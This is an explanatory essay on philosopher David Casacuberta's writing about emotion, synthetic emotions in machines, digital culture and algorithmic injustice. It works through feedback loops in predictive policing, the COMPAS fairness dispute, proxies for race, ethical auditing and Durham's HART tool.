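# David Casacuberta on artificial intelligence, ethics and the mind

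## 1997 to 2017: emotion, digital culture and the mind

David Casacuberta is a philosopher of science in Barcelona who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), digital culture and the human mind. He earned his first degree in 1991 and his doctorate in 1997 at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB), where he is now a tenured lecturer in philosophy and studies bias in medical AI. He also teaches at EINA, a design and art school in the same city. According to the school's page about him, *David Casacuberta*, he holds a master's degree in cognitive science and language.

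Casacuberta writes for specialists in journals such as *AI & Society*. His essays for a wider public include pieces for the Centre de Cultura Contemporània de Barcelona (CCCB), a public cultural centre, and *TELOS*, a magazine on technology and society. His books include *¿Qué es una emoción?* (*What Is an Emotion?*, 2000), *Creación colectiva* (*Collective Creation*, 2003) and *La era de Casandra* (*The Age of Cassandra*, 2021), described in its subtitle as a defence of not knowing. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor David Casacuberta* also lists *La mente humana: cinco enigmas y cien preguntas* (*The Human Mind: Five Enigmas and a Hundred Questions*).

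### Rules and examples

Much of what Casacuberta argues about machines depends on how engineers build them. Suppose an office wants a program that separates junk mail from real mail. In symbolic AI, the older approach, a programmer writes explicit rules for sorting the mail, such as putting a message in the junk folder if it mentions a prize and the sender is unknown. The program reasons with those rules, and anyone can read them to see why it junked a message.

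In machine learning, a program learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. To build a junk mail filter, for example, a programmer might collect ten thousand old messages that staff have already sorted. The program gives each word a numerical weight, guesses whether a message is junk, compares its guess with the staff's decision, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. After many rounds, it can sort new messages. The ten thousand sorted messages are its training data, and the program picks up their faults. If the staff used to throw away every message from one harmless supplier, the program will probably do so too, even though nobody wrote a rule about that supplier.

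### What an emotion is

Casacuberta came to artificial intelligence through the study of the mind. His thesis of October 1997 had the same title as his 2000 book, *¿Qué es una emoción?* He had to overcome the American psychologist William James's view that an emotion is only the perception of changes in one's own body. On this view, people are sad because they cry, rather than the other way round.

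In a short early paper, *Actualidad de la concepción cartesiana de las emociones* (*The Relevance Today of the Cartesian View of the Emotions*), Casacuberta collected the main objections to the view that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes. Patients who have lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and what one's muscles are doing, still feel emotions as well as anyone else. People can be angry without noticing it, which should be impossible if anger is a perception, just as an unfelt toothache is impossible. Emotions also explain actions, as in "His fear drove him to jump out of the window." Casacuberta thought this sentence would no longer explain the jump if "fear" were replaced with a fast pulse, sweat and a feeling in the gut.

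These objections vary in strength. Someone without proprioception may still feel a pounding heart or a turning stomach, and James counted those among the perceptions that make up an emotion, so the clinical cases do not refute him. Casacuberta concedes in a footnote that an unconscious toothache may be possible in conditions like blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond to things they are not aware of seeing. The objection about causes is stronger, but perceptions often cause actions, as when people smell smoke and leave the building. James cannot easily account for the object of an emotion. A person in love is in love with someone, and a list of bodily sensations does not include that someone.

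Casacuberta found a better model in Descartes, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio had blamed for the long neglect of emotion. In Descartes's account of love, the intellect's representation of a lovable object causes changes in the muscles, gut and blood, and these changes make the soul dwell on the object. Bodily feeling is thus a middle step in a causal process.

The book's own definition is similar. As Casacuberta and Vallverdú restate it in *Emociones sintéticas* (2010) (*Synthetic Emotions*), an emotion is a central psychological process that readjusts a person's goals and plans according to their values. Every living thing has a hierarchy of goals. Survival and reproduction are at the top, keeping one's body whole or having a good job are lower, and buying a record or washing the car are lower still. People usually don't notice the highest goals because nothing threatens them. But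 if a driver runs a red light while a man is crossing the street to buy the new Arcade Fire record, fear makes survival more important than the record, and his body jumps before he has reasoned about anything.

Two conditions distinguish emotions from similar states. First, part of the reaction must be automatic and universal. Ducking and a frightened face are part of fear, but phoning the police is not, even though fear may prompt it. Second, a feeling must always accompany the reaction. If two people run from the same danger, one in panic and the other calmly, only the first is afraid. Under this definition, a reflex such as shutting one's eyes against a bright light is not an emotion, and neither is deciding to order an orange because one remembers the doctor's ban on chocolate and cream.

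The article's claim that emotion requires feeling is in tension with its acceptance of unconscious emotions, such as an anger that makes someone aggressive and that the person later explains away with invented reasons. One could reply that the person has the feeling but fails to attend to it. But then someone can have a feeling without knowing it, and it becomes harder to tell, from outside or even from inside, who or what has one. This is a marginal problem for a theory of human emotion, but it is most of the difficulty in deciding whether a machine has emotions. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of emotion since then. A later survey of the rival theories, also called *¿Qué es una emoción?*, considers whether some of their difficulties come from the theories' own philosophical commitments.

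### Why a machine might need emotions

Jordi Vallverdú, Casacuberta's co-author, is a philosopher of science and computing at the same university. Together they edited the *Handbook of Research on Synthetic Emotions and Sociable Robotics*, which Authorea's *Jordi Vallverdu* dates to 2009. Their work related to affective computing, the attempt to build machines that detect, display or use emotion. In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar distinguish the history of users growing attached to their devices from that of computer scientists taking up emotion as a subject. Casacuberta and Vallverdú made arguments relevant to both histories.

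Casacuberta and Vallverdú's boldest argument is that intelligence requires motivation, and motivation requires emotion. They draw on Damasio's patients with prefrontal lobe damage, who could not run their lives even though their memory and reasoning were intact. One, an office worker, would begin a letter, get up after two minutes to tidy the filing cabinet, make a call, start reading a report, drop it before the end of the first page and return to the letter. Damasio argues that people normally remember and imagine their options with fear, pleasure or boredom attached. Someone deciding whether to drive to the theatre, for example, remembers how exasperating it was to spend twenty minutes looking for a parking space last time. These feelings make some facts count more than others, and without them nothing stands out as relevant.

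There is good evidence for this claim about people, but extending it to machines is much less secure. Damage to a system that evolved with emotions shows what that system relies on, but a different kind of system might rank its goals in another way. The article itself includes a counterexample in Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which could always rank one move above another. Casacuberta and Vallverdú answer that nobody would call Deep Blue intelligent in the broad sense. That may be true, but its narrowness could have causes other than a lack of emotion. The argument also depends on what counts as an emotion. If any signal that reorders goals counts, their conclusion is nearly true by definition, and Deep Blue may have had some emotion. If an emotion requires feeling, the office worker's case does not show that a machine needs one.

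Their argument from communication is more modest and easier to defend. People treat computers socially whether they mean to or not. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two American researchers, found that people who had taken a course on a computer judged it more harshly when they evaluated it on a different machine, as if to avoid being rude to the first. A pupil will therefore give up on a teaching program that answers the eighteenth failed attempt with the same "try again" as the first. A program that could detect frustration might change the question or go back a step, and it would not need to feel anything to do so. Kismet, a robot face with ears, eyes, lips and eyebrows that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, responded to people's emotions with expressions and sounds. Casacuberta and Vallverdú ask whether it has emotions and answer that it simulates them.

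They also warned that designers must address privacy from the start, because a program that reads tone of voice and facial expression also records them. They considered this especially important because these applications had the most commercial promise.

### The Panic Room

Casacuberta and Vallverdú also built a model. They divided AI into two traditions. Top-down researchers give a machine symbols and rules for reasoning about the world, as Douglas Lenat did with Cyc, his attempt to write down common sense in some 100,000 concepts and a million statements. Bottom-up researchers, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, start with simple machines that sense and act, and hope that intelligence will emerge as the machines grow more complex. Casacuberta and Vallverdú thought that a list of facts about fear would never amount to fear, so they took the bottom-up approach and started with pain and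 pleasure.

Their system, the Panic Room, was a computer simulation of a space fitted with sensors that should notice danger to the people inside. It worked in four steps:

1. Sensors deliver signals that describe the surroundings.
2. The system labels each signal as positive or negative.
3. The label produces a signal of its own, which alters how the system processes whatever it senses next.
4. If the signals point to danger, the system sets off a response that its designers built in.

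A smoke alarm performs the first, second and fourth steps. The third makes the model interesting because a system that has just encountered something bad processes the next reading differently, which is a crude version of what a mood does. Casacuberta and Vallverdú called these states protoemotions, meaning states with some but not all of the core properties of biological emotions. The first version, written in Python, relied on fixed responses. The second had a small memory and recorded the paths that people and the program had taken through the simulation, as a step towards learning from experience. Another simulation, the Game of Emotions, was used to study how complex emotions might develop from pain and pleasure. It used genetic algorithms, which vary a population of programs and keep the ones that do best.

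The Panic Room has the automatic reaction described in the 2000 definition and a faint version of the readjustment, but it has no feeling. Its makers had already explained why that matters, borrowing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that a simulated storm is not a storm because the computer does not get wet. They write that simulated emotions may be useful in a classroom or a toy but add very little to a theory of emotion in AI, and they call for artificial environments that actually have pain or pleasure. By this standard, their own program only simulates emotion. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Jordi Vallverdú* records his hope that feeling might emerge once a system of this kind is complex enough. This conjecture suggests where to look for feeling but includes no test for having found it. The article also does not address whether anyone should build something that can feel pain.

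Vallverdú later worked with researchers at Kazan Federal University to simulate basic emotions as combinations of the neurotransmitters dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline (UABDivulga, 2019). This brings the model closer to the chemistry of the brain, but Dennett's point that a simulated storm is not a real one also applies to simulated dopamine.

Casacuberta also worked on *DJ El Niño*, an experimental art project in which a program chose music, and described it in *AI & Society* in 2004. The program was meant to choose differently from a human DJ while keeping its selections emotionally coherent. The audience would supply the emotion, and a listener might remark that the computer must be in a very bad mood.

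### The public as creator

In *Creación colectiva*, published by Gedisa in 2003, Casacuberta argues that on the internet the creator is the public, a thesis stated in the book's subtitle. He considers collective creation the most revolutionary thing in digital culture, and says that the possibility of making culture together is what most distinguishes it from traditional culture. According to the CCCB Lab, the cultural centre's online publication, the book won the Epson Foundation's Eusebi Colomer prize for an essay on the new technological society, and *X-Reloaded*, which he made with Marco Bellonzi, won first prize for net.art (art made for the internet) in a Spanish Ministry of Culture competition. His later essay in a volume by the collective ZEMOS98 is titled "Cada hombre, un artista" ("Every Man an Artist"), a slogan of the German artist Joseph Beuys.

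The word "possibility" is important here. In 2003, a person with a computer and a connection could alter a programme and send it back out, which a television viewer in 1980 could not do. But the technology did not determine whether people would do this, or who would own the places where they did. Casacuberta's practical work suggests that he knew this. Interacció's *Casacuberta, David*, a page of the Barcelona provincial council's cultural service, describes his part in European projects that used new technologies against social exclusion. At a conference on cultural democracy in 2010, he gave guidelines for art projects that encourage participation, which would be unnecessary if participation happened by itself.

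He also wrote about the law of cyberspace. In one paper he asks whether cyberspace needs new rights, using the example of how an internet bill of rights should define online privacy. Another paper is about how an online community was created in Spain. Together with the warning about machines that read faces, these papers show that he was concerned about the information networks collect about people well before he wrote about using programs to make decisions about them.

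### Artificial wisdom

In *The Quest for Artificial Wisdom* (2013), Casacuberta returned to the subject of the mind. He argued that AI researchers had forgotten their original aim of building machines that would help people understand intelligence, and now cared mostly about practical results. He wanted AI to join the "contemplative sciences", which study states of mind such as deep concentration and meditation, and he proposed a research programme to build computational systems that model at least some aspects of human wisdom. He cited thinkers outside the symbolic tradition, including Francisco Varela, who wanted to combine brain science with disciplined first-person reports of experience, and Tim van Gelder, who described thinking as continuous change in a system over time rather than a sequence of operations on symbols.

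Others have since taken up wisdom as a goal for AI, but with a different worry. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan argued for giving it priority, and quotes Karlan warning against ignoring the social and political systems in which people and machines act together. A government might use good technology to control its citizens, and modelling the wise mind would not prevent that.

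By 2017 Casacuberta firmly held that thinking well requires a sense of what matters, which people get from values and feelings that no list of rules contains. He had left open whether a machine could have such a sense, and he would later be agnostic about whether AI will ever reach the human level. The work on synthetic emotions assumed that machines would be companions, tutors and instruments. A program that feels nothing, learns from old files and decides who gets a loan needs a different kind of criticism, because it can do harm whether or not it has a mind.

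## 2018 to 2020: how biased data leads to unjust decisions

Casacuberta began that criticism in "Algorithmic Injustice", which the CCCB Lab published no later than March 2017. In it he told the story of Mary Bollender, a single mother in Las Vegas. One morning in 2014 she wanted to drive her feverish ten-year-old daughter to the emergency room, but her car repayment was three days late and the bank had remotely activated a device that kept the car from starting. "Algorithmic injustice" became his term for unfair decisions about people that result from automated systems.

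His main example in that essay is a machine learning program that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. It is trained on past borrowers' records, including their age, sex, wages, neighbourhood and late payments. If borrowers in a poor neighbourhood default more often, and single mothers often pay late, the program will reject a single mother from that neighbourhood. Developers usually ask only whether the program is accurate enough to replace a person. Casacuberta accepts that the rejection may be statistically correct, but asks whether it is fair, since she might have repaid and is refused the loan because of what other borrowers did.

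He also objected that such programs are black boxes, because it is almost impossible to discover why they reach a given decision. He described an American army project to recognise camouflaged tanks, in which the program had learned to detect the position of the sun instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken at a different time of day. The story circulates in many versions and may be a legend, though the type of error is real. A reader, Ramon Crehuet, pointed out that the story weakens the argument, since the researchers did find out what the program was using. He added that single mothers in poor neighbourhoods struggled to get credit long before machine learning. Casacuberta conceded that opacity was not the main source of injustice, only an extra one that people tend to overlook. Bollender's case supports Crehuet, because blocking a car after a missed payment takes one simple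 rule that anyone could read and that needs no training data.

### Tools and their purposes

Casacuberta made a stronger case around 2018 in "Bias in a Feedback Loop: Fuelling Algorithmic Injustice", also for the CCCB Lab. The UNESCO Chair in Bioethics at the University of Barcelona lists the Catalan version as *Biaix en bucle: alimentant la injustícia algorítmica*. In it he attacks technological solutionism, the belief that most social problems come from human inefficiency and that digital technology can fix them. If judges are biased, a solutionist will propose letting programs decide. If the programs are biased too, the solutionist will reply that people produced the bias, that an algorithm is as neutral as a knife, and that more algorithms can find and remove the bias.

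Casacuberta answers that people design every knife for a particular use, as they design a scalpel for surgery. Someone could cut watermelons with a guillotine, but its makers built it to cut off heads. Volkswagen's emissions software wasn't neutral either, because its programmers wrote it to make diesel cars appear cleaner than they were.

These examples show that a designer's purpose can carry moral weight. A solutionist could agree and still put all the blame on people, since it was Volkswagen's staff who chose to deceive. A bank's loan program also has an ordinary purpose, which is to predict repayment. The argument about design therefore misses the cases that worry Casacuberta most, in which nobody intends any harm. For those he relies on an argument about data:

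1. A program learns from records of an unequal society.
2. Its estimates reproduce the inequality in those records.
3. Banks and courts act on the estimates by refusing loans or detaining people.
4. Their decisions make society slightly more unequal.
5. The program learns from the new records, and the process starts again.

Casacuberta compares this feedback loop to an electric guitar left beside its amplifier, where the sound gets louder until it hurts the ears. Judges may be as biased as any program, but they must explain their decisions, and other people can criticise those decisions or appeal against them. A program that reports a probability gives people no reasons to examine.

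The feedback loop can also occur through the training data alone. In *Inteligencia artificial y la búsqueda de una sociedad más justa* (*Artificial Intelligence and the Search for a More Just Society*), an essay in issue 113 of *TELOS*, Casacuberta imagines courts that train new programs on the decisions of old ones, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from its own games of Go. The bias would then persist even if the decisions had no effect on society. A related problem in lending is that a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot use its records to correct mistaken rejections.

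### Two districts

A simple calculation shows when such a loop grows. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past policing recorded 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. In each round, police detect another 100 offences, but only where they patrol. The table gives the first district's share of all recorded offences under three ways of assigning patrols.

| Where patrols go | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
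|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the records | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 87% |
| Half split evenly, half in proportion to the records | 60% | 57.5% | 56% |

When the police allocate patrols in proportion to the records, the first district accounts for 60 of the 100 new offences, and its share stays at 60%. The police would probably take this as confirmation, because they expected to find 60% of crime there and did. When they send every patrol to the district with more records, all 100 new offences come from it, and its total rises from 60 out of 100 to 160 out of 200. If they spread half their patrols evenly across the districts, the original error slowly fades, though some of it remains after two rounds.

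However, the proportional rule can still exaggerate a real difference in crime. If the first district has 10% more crime than the second, it should have about 52% of the records. But if it starts with 60%, its share rises every round and eventually approaches 100%, because it gets more patrols and each patrol finds slightly more crime.

Danielle Ensign, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues studied this mechanism in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). Predictive policing software uses crime records to advise police on where to patrol. They modelled the records as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each district. Drawing a ball decides which district gets the patrol, and each offence the patrol finds adds another ball of that district's colour. They showed that police can keep returning to the same places whatever the true crime rates are. They also found that discarding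 some of the offences found in heavily patrolled districts corrects the records to reflect crime rather than patrols.

The solutionist part of the argument follows from this, since an algorithm can correct a loop that people understand. But a single correction is often not enough. *Closing the Loop* (2023) notes that researchers have designed fairness fixes for systems that stay the same, and that feedback often makes those fixes ineffective in the long term. Casacuberta's guitar is a better comparison than he may have intended, because it howls only if each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder, and turning down the volume stops it. He was more careful in *TELOS* than in the earlier essay, writing that the loop would at least preserve the bias and very probably extend it.

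### COMPAS

The central example in the *TELOS* essay is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Casacuberta writes that it rated a white man who had committed several armed robberies as low risk, but gave the highest risk score to a young black person with only minor offences. The two resemble Vernon Prater and Brisha Borden in ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, although Borden scored 8 out of 10. When ProPublica published, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

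One pair of defendants proves little, since any imperfect program will make some mistakes that look absurd afterwards. ProPublica's statistics are better evidence. According to its account of its methods, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, its reporters looked at more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared their scores with what happened over the next two years. The data file for the two-year analysis, which *Predicting Crime* reworks as a statistics lesson, covers 7,214 people. ProPublica's main figures, counting medium and high scores as "higher risk", were these:

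| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk score and reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flagged. It was about twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the program's overall error rate was roughly the same for both groups. Northpointe, the developer, disputed the charge of bias, relying on the kind of comparison in the last row, where a higher-risk score means nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

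Both sides could be right about their figures, because the two standards of fairness conflict. Imagine two groups of 100 people. In the first, 50 will reoffend, and in the second, 20 will. In each group, a program flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 do not, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 50 people who would not reoffend. In the second group it flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend and 8 do not, so it wrongly flags 10% of the 80 who would not reoffend. The program catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

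The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, then

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

When the outcome a program predicts is more common in one group than in another, a program that makes mistakes cannot have the same precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct), true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups. Better engineering can reduce the disparity, but only perfect prediction would eliminate it.

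ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows. Correcting this error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes how reliable the warnings look but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in wrongful warnings remains.

This weakens Casacuberta's reading of the case. He reasons that if the database captures the criteria American courts use for bail, then the court system is racist. But COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, not what a judge would decide, and unequal false positive rates would appear even if no judge had ever been biased. His argument needs to start from the two districts instead. ProPublica could count only the offences that came to official attention, which depend partly on where the police look. Some of the difference between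 51% and 39% may therefore come from policing, though the COMPAS figures cannot show how much. The mathematics also partly supports Casacuberta, because someone has to decide which kind of error matters more when a harmless person may go to jail, and data alone cannot answer that question.

### Deleting race from the file

The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, but Casacuberta explains that leaving it out does not solve the problem of bias. If earlier judges took ethnic origin into account, consciously or not, a program that learns from their decisions can infer it from a proxy, such as the defendant's neighbourhood combined with their full name.

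Suppose judges used to detain 60% of minority defendants and 30% of majority defendants on identical charges. If 90% of defendants in the east of the city and 10% in the west belong to the minority, the judges will have detained 57% of defendants from the east and 33% from the west. A program trained to match those decisions, without data on ethnicity, can use addresses to make its predictions more accurate, so it will recommend detention more often for people in the east. This includes the few majority defendants who live there, for whom it will recommend detention more often than the judges ordered it. Adding surnames to the data would let the program separate the two groups more accurately and bring its recommendations closer to the judges' original bias.

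Deleting the neighbourhood as well would remove one proxy but leave others, some of which may contain information that a court has good reason to use. Discrimination is also harder to find without data on ethnicity. ProPublica could compare error rates only because the Florida files recorded race, but many European authorities do not collect that information. Legal scholars have since taken up both of Casacuberta's mechanisms. *Five forms of algorithmic discrimination* (2025), an article in the Spanish law journal *InDret*, treats proxies and feedback loops as distinct forms of discrimination.

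### What can be automated

Casacuberta's first remedy is a public debate among AI experts, humanities scholars, social organisations and the general public about which decisions to automate. His test, given in the loop essay for the CCCB Lab, is whether the decision can be "directly extracted from data". Engineers can work out the maximum weight a bridge will bear, so they can automate that calculation, but he leaves the question of whether a social network's design respects diversity to people who understand basic rights and freedoms.

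The bridge is a harder case than he suggests. Engineers can estimate the load at which it would collapse, but the legal limit includes a safety margin, and the size of that margin depends on how much risk of death a society will accept to save money or let heavier lorries cross. Data can inform that choice but not determine it. If the test excludes every decision that involves values, it excludes setting the bridge's limit and almost everything else worth automating.

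The British school exams of 2020 show how easily a value judgement can be mistaken for a calculation. Students had missed classes, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades. It combined teachers' estimates and rankings with each school's results over the previous three years. Somebody had decided that keeping grades in line with earlier years mattered more than recognising an exceptional student at a weak school, though predicting a student's grade can look like a question for data alone. According to CCCB Lab's *Can AI create a more just world?*, the algorithm lowered the teachers' grades in 40% of cases. Strong students at schools with poor records lost university places.

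Casacuberta's test works better when applied to each part of a decision separately. A program can estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, while people decide what chance is good enough, which errors are worse, and whether the bank may use the applicant's neighbourhood.

He also wants the final decision to rest with people who can explain why they took one decision and not another. This follows from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's distinction between causes and reasons. But judges already made the final decisions when they used COMPAS scores, and a busy judge can follow the score and find reasons for it afterwards. The European Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Casacuberta's safeguard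 therefore needs people with the time, information and authority to disagree with the program.

### The ethical auditor

The *TELOS* essay is more hopeful than the earlier ones. In it, Casacuberta argues that a biased decision is much easier to find in an algorithm than in a person, and that changing an algorithm is much easier than changing a judge's mentality. He expects a new profession to develop, that of the *auditor ético* (ethical auditor), who examines decision systems to check whether their results are just.

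This is compatible with his earlier complaint that nobody can tell why a program rejected an applicant, because an auditor can find bias without knowing its cause. ProPublica found bias in COMPAS from its scores and later records, without seeing the formula. An auditor with access to a loan program can also submit the same application a thousand times and change only the surname. Judges can't be tested that way, partly because people are inconsistent. *Cerrando una brecha* (2023) (*Closing a Gap*) observes that one person may decide the same case in opposite ways depending on their state of mind, while an algorithm gives the same answer each time. According to Museu de l'Art Prohibit's *How can we challenge the algorithm?*, Casacuberta complained in 2024 that an algorithm "will always do the same bias". He was worried that this would standardise culture, but the same consistency makes bias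 easier for an auditor to detect.

This advantage has limits. According to another article in *TELOS*, two models trained on the same data can give the same person different ratings, one high risk and the other low, so a program can be consistent and still arbitrary. Finding out how a program reaches its decisions is a bigger obstacle. In Esade's *Opening the black box*, Irene Unceta identifies three causes of opacity. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to understand them, and machine learning models are too complex even for their creators to trace. A victim of discrimination faces all three. The lawyer Pere Vidal told the Catalan newspaper Ara (2017) that complainants need a computing expert's report to show that an algorithm uses forbidden criteria, and that such evidence is hard to get.

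Correcting the program may also be harder than Casacuberta expected. A developer could equalise the false positive rates in COMPAS by setting different thresholds for black and white defendants, but the court would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. An auditor's report would have to state which standard of fairness such a system meets and whom that standard disadvantages, rather than simply certify that the system is just.

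Researchers were already studying how to audit algorithms when Casacuberta named the profession. In *How to evaluate automated decision systems* (2018), Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik trace early academic work on discrimination in machine learning to 2010 and 2011, and survey the main auditing methods and their limits. European law has since adopted much of what Casacuberta wanted, though it usually doesn't require an independent auditor. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many systems for lending, hiring, university admissions and policing as high-risk. Their developers must check training data for bias and make human oversight possible. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, the feedback loop Casacuberta described. The Act also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions,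 to detect and correct bias.

But for most of these systems, the developer checks its own compliance. Some users, including public authorities and banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, but they too may do this themselves. The Act set most of these duties to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months. The closest equivalent to Casacuberta's auditor is in another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. That law covers the social networks he used as an example, but not the courts or most lenders.

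Spanish rules on public algorithms are mostly softer. A 2022 equality law directs public bodies to encourage transparency and reduce bias where technically feasible, and to promote impact assessments. Barcelona's city council has approved an internal protocol for its algorithmic systems, according to Canòdrom's *AI, Rights and Democracy*. Outsiders have struggled to get access to government algorithms. Electricity companies used a government program called BOSCO to decide which households qualified for help with their bills, and it rejected eligible families. The foundation Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused. In September 2025, after years of litigation, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand it over.

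## 2018 to 2020: whether a machine can judge

Audits and published source code can show whether a program treats people unequally, but Casacuberta thought some programs would be unacceptable even if an audit found nothing wrong. He argued this in the sequel to his essay on feedback loops, which CCCB Lab published no later than June 2018. It opens with an imaginary judge who tells a defendant that he is guilty, considering his first name, age, neighbourhood and school grades.

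The Prindle Institute (2026) observes that most research on algorithmic fairness is about how to remove biased data or adjust the outcomes. Neither would answer Casacuberta's objection, because he would object to the program even if it were right every time.

### Causes and reasons

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A court must justify a guilty verdict with reasons, which make sense of what a person did in the light of human values.
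2. A machine learning program predicts crime from correlations, such as the one between a neighbourhood and past offences.
3. Correlations are not reasons. Causes are not reasons either, so a future program that knew exactly what makes people commit crimes would still have none to give.
4. A verdict based on such a program would therefore lack a justification, even if the program never made a mistake.
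5. So a perfectly accurate predictor of crime would be incompatible with justice.

The third step rests on the distinction between causes and reasons that von Wright drew in *Explanation and Understanding*. Suppose a man breaks a window. Signals from his brain to his arm are among the causes. His reason may be that he heard a child screaming inside, and a court would want to know that reason.

Casacuberta also cites an aphorism from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, in which a judge who looked at causes instead of reasons would always let the accused go free. He gives no section number, and the remark looks like a loose paraphrase. Section 217 separates the causes of following a rule from its justification, but it does not mention a judge. A closer match appears in Wittgenstein's lectures on aesthetics, where he says that a law court expects a man to know his motive, but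 not the laws that govern his body and mind. The claim about acquittal is also doubtful, because courts excuse people for some causes, such as severe mental illness, but convict many people whose unhappy childhoods they know about.

"Reasons" also has two meanings in this argument, the accused's reasons for acting and the court's reasons for convicting. The Wittgenstein remark is about the accused's reasons, but the argument depends on the court's. A court must have grounds to convict a thief, even if it never learns why he stole.

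An example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen supports Casacuberta here. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator about whom they know nothing else. He probably climbed the fence, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not, yet it seems unjust to make him pay. It would still seem unjust if only one person in the thousand had paid, but not if nobody had, because the figure would then prove that he climbed the fence. Casacuberta's argument is therefore weakest in the case he chose to make it striking, that of perfect accuracy, because a program that was never wrong about past crimes would provide evidence just as a witness who was never wrong would.

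If the program predicts future crimes, a simpler objection is that the person has not done anything yet. That objection doesn't depend on the difference between causes and reasons. However, Casacuberta's conclusion has support from the Spanish judge Antonio del Moral, who holds in *Inteligencia artificial y justicia penal* (*Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*) that machines would make no mistakes but would not do justice, because a judge weighs factors that cannot be reduced to data.

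### What Durham's police used

Casacuberta's real example was HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool), a machine learning program that police in Durham, in northern England, used on people they had arrested. He wrote that it relied on neighbourhood, ethnic origin inferred from first names, and school absences to find "disconnected youths" who might commit crimes.

He was mostly wrong about the data. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, lists the program's 34 inputs. Thirty describe the current offence, the suspect's criminal record and earlier dealings with the police. The other four are age, gender, postcode area and a code from Mosaic, a commercial system that sorts neighbourhoods and households into types for marketing.

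Mosaic probably explains the mistake. The credit reference company Experian built it from sources that included school exam results and benefit payments, according to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018). One of its types was "Disconnected Youth". Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* describes how Experian also gave the types typical first names, such as Abdi and Asha for "Crowded Kaleidoscope". So the names illustrated a marketing category, and the police did not enter the suspect's own name. Casacuberta's point about proxies still holds, because another type was called "Asian Heritage" and the program could learn from it.

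HART forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a lesser one (moderate) or none (low). It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote for an answer. One man got 115 votes for high risk, 196 for moderate and 198 for low, so he was rated low risk by a margin of two votes out of 509. Police later arrested him for arson with intent to endanger life and for wounding. A court found him not guilty, but Urwin still counted the forecast as a dangerous error. A version of HART that was always right by that measure would have predicted his arrest, whether or not he had committed a crime. Casacuberta could have used this case to show that a "100% effective" system can still be wrong about guilt.

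### A forecast is not a verdict

But nobody used HART to find anyone guilty. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), who included two of the people behind the tool, explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that its forecasts advised custody officers, who kept their discretion. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that offered a way to avoid prosecution. Judges deciding on bail also have to consider what a defendant is likely to do next. A forecast is a good reason for decisions like these, so the third step of Casacuberta's argument fails outside the trial.

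Someone has to make the forecast, and people are not very good at it. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that critics often forget to compare the tools with unaided human judgement. They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which the tools were generally more accurate. HART was right in 62.8% of cases when its developers tested it on nearly 15,000 custody records from 2013, but Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that it did only slightly better overall than custody sergeants. Fair Trials compares a later figure of 53.8% to flipping a coin, but the comparison is unfair because HART had to choose among three answers, not two.

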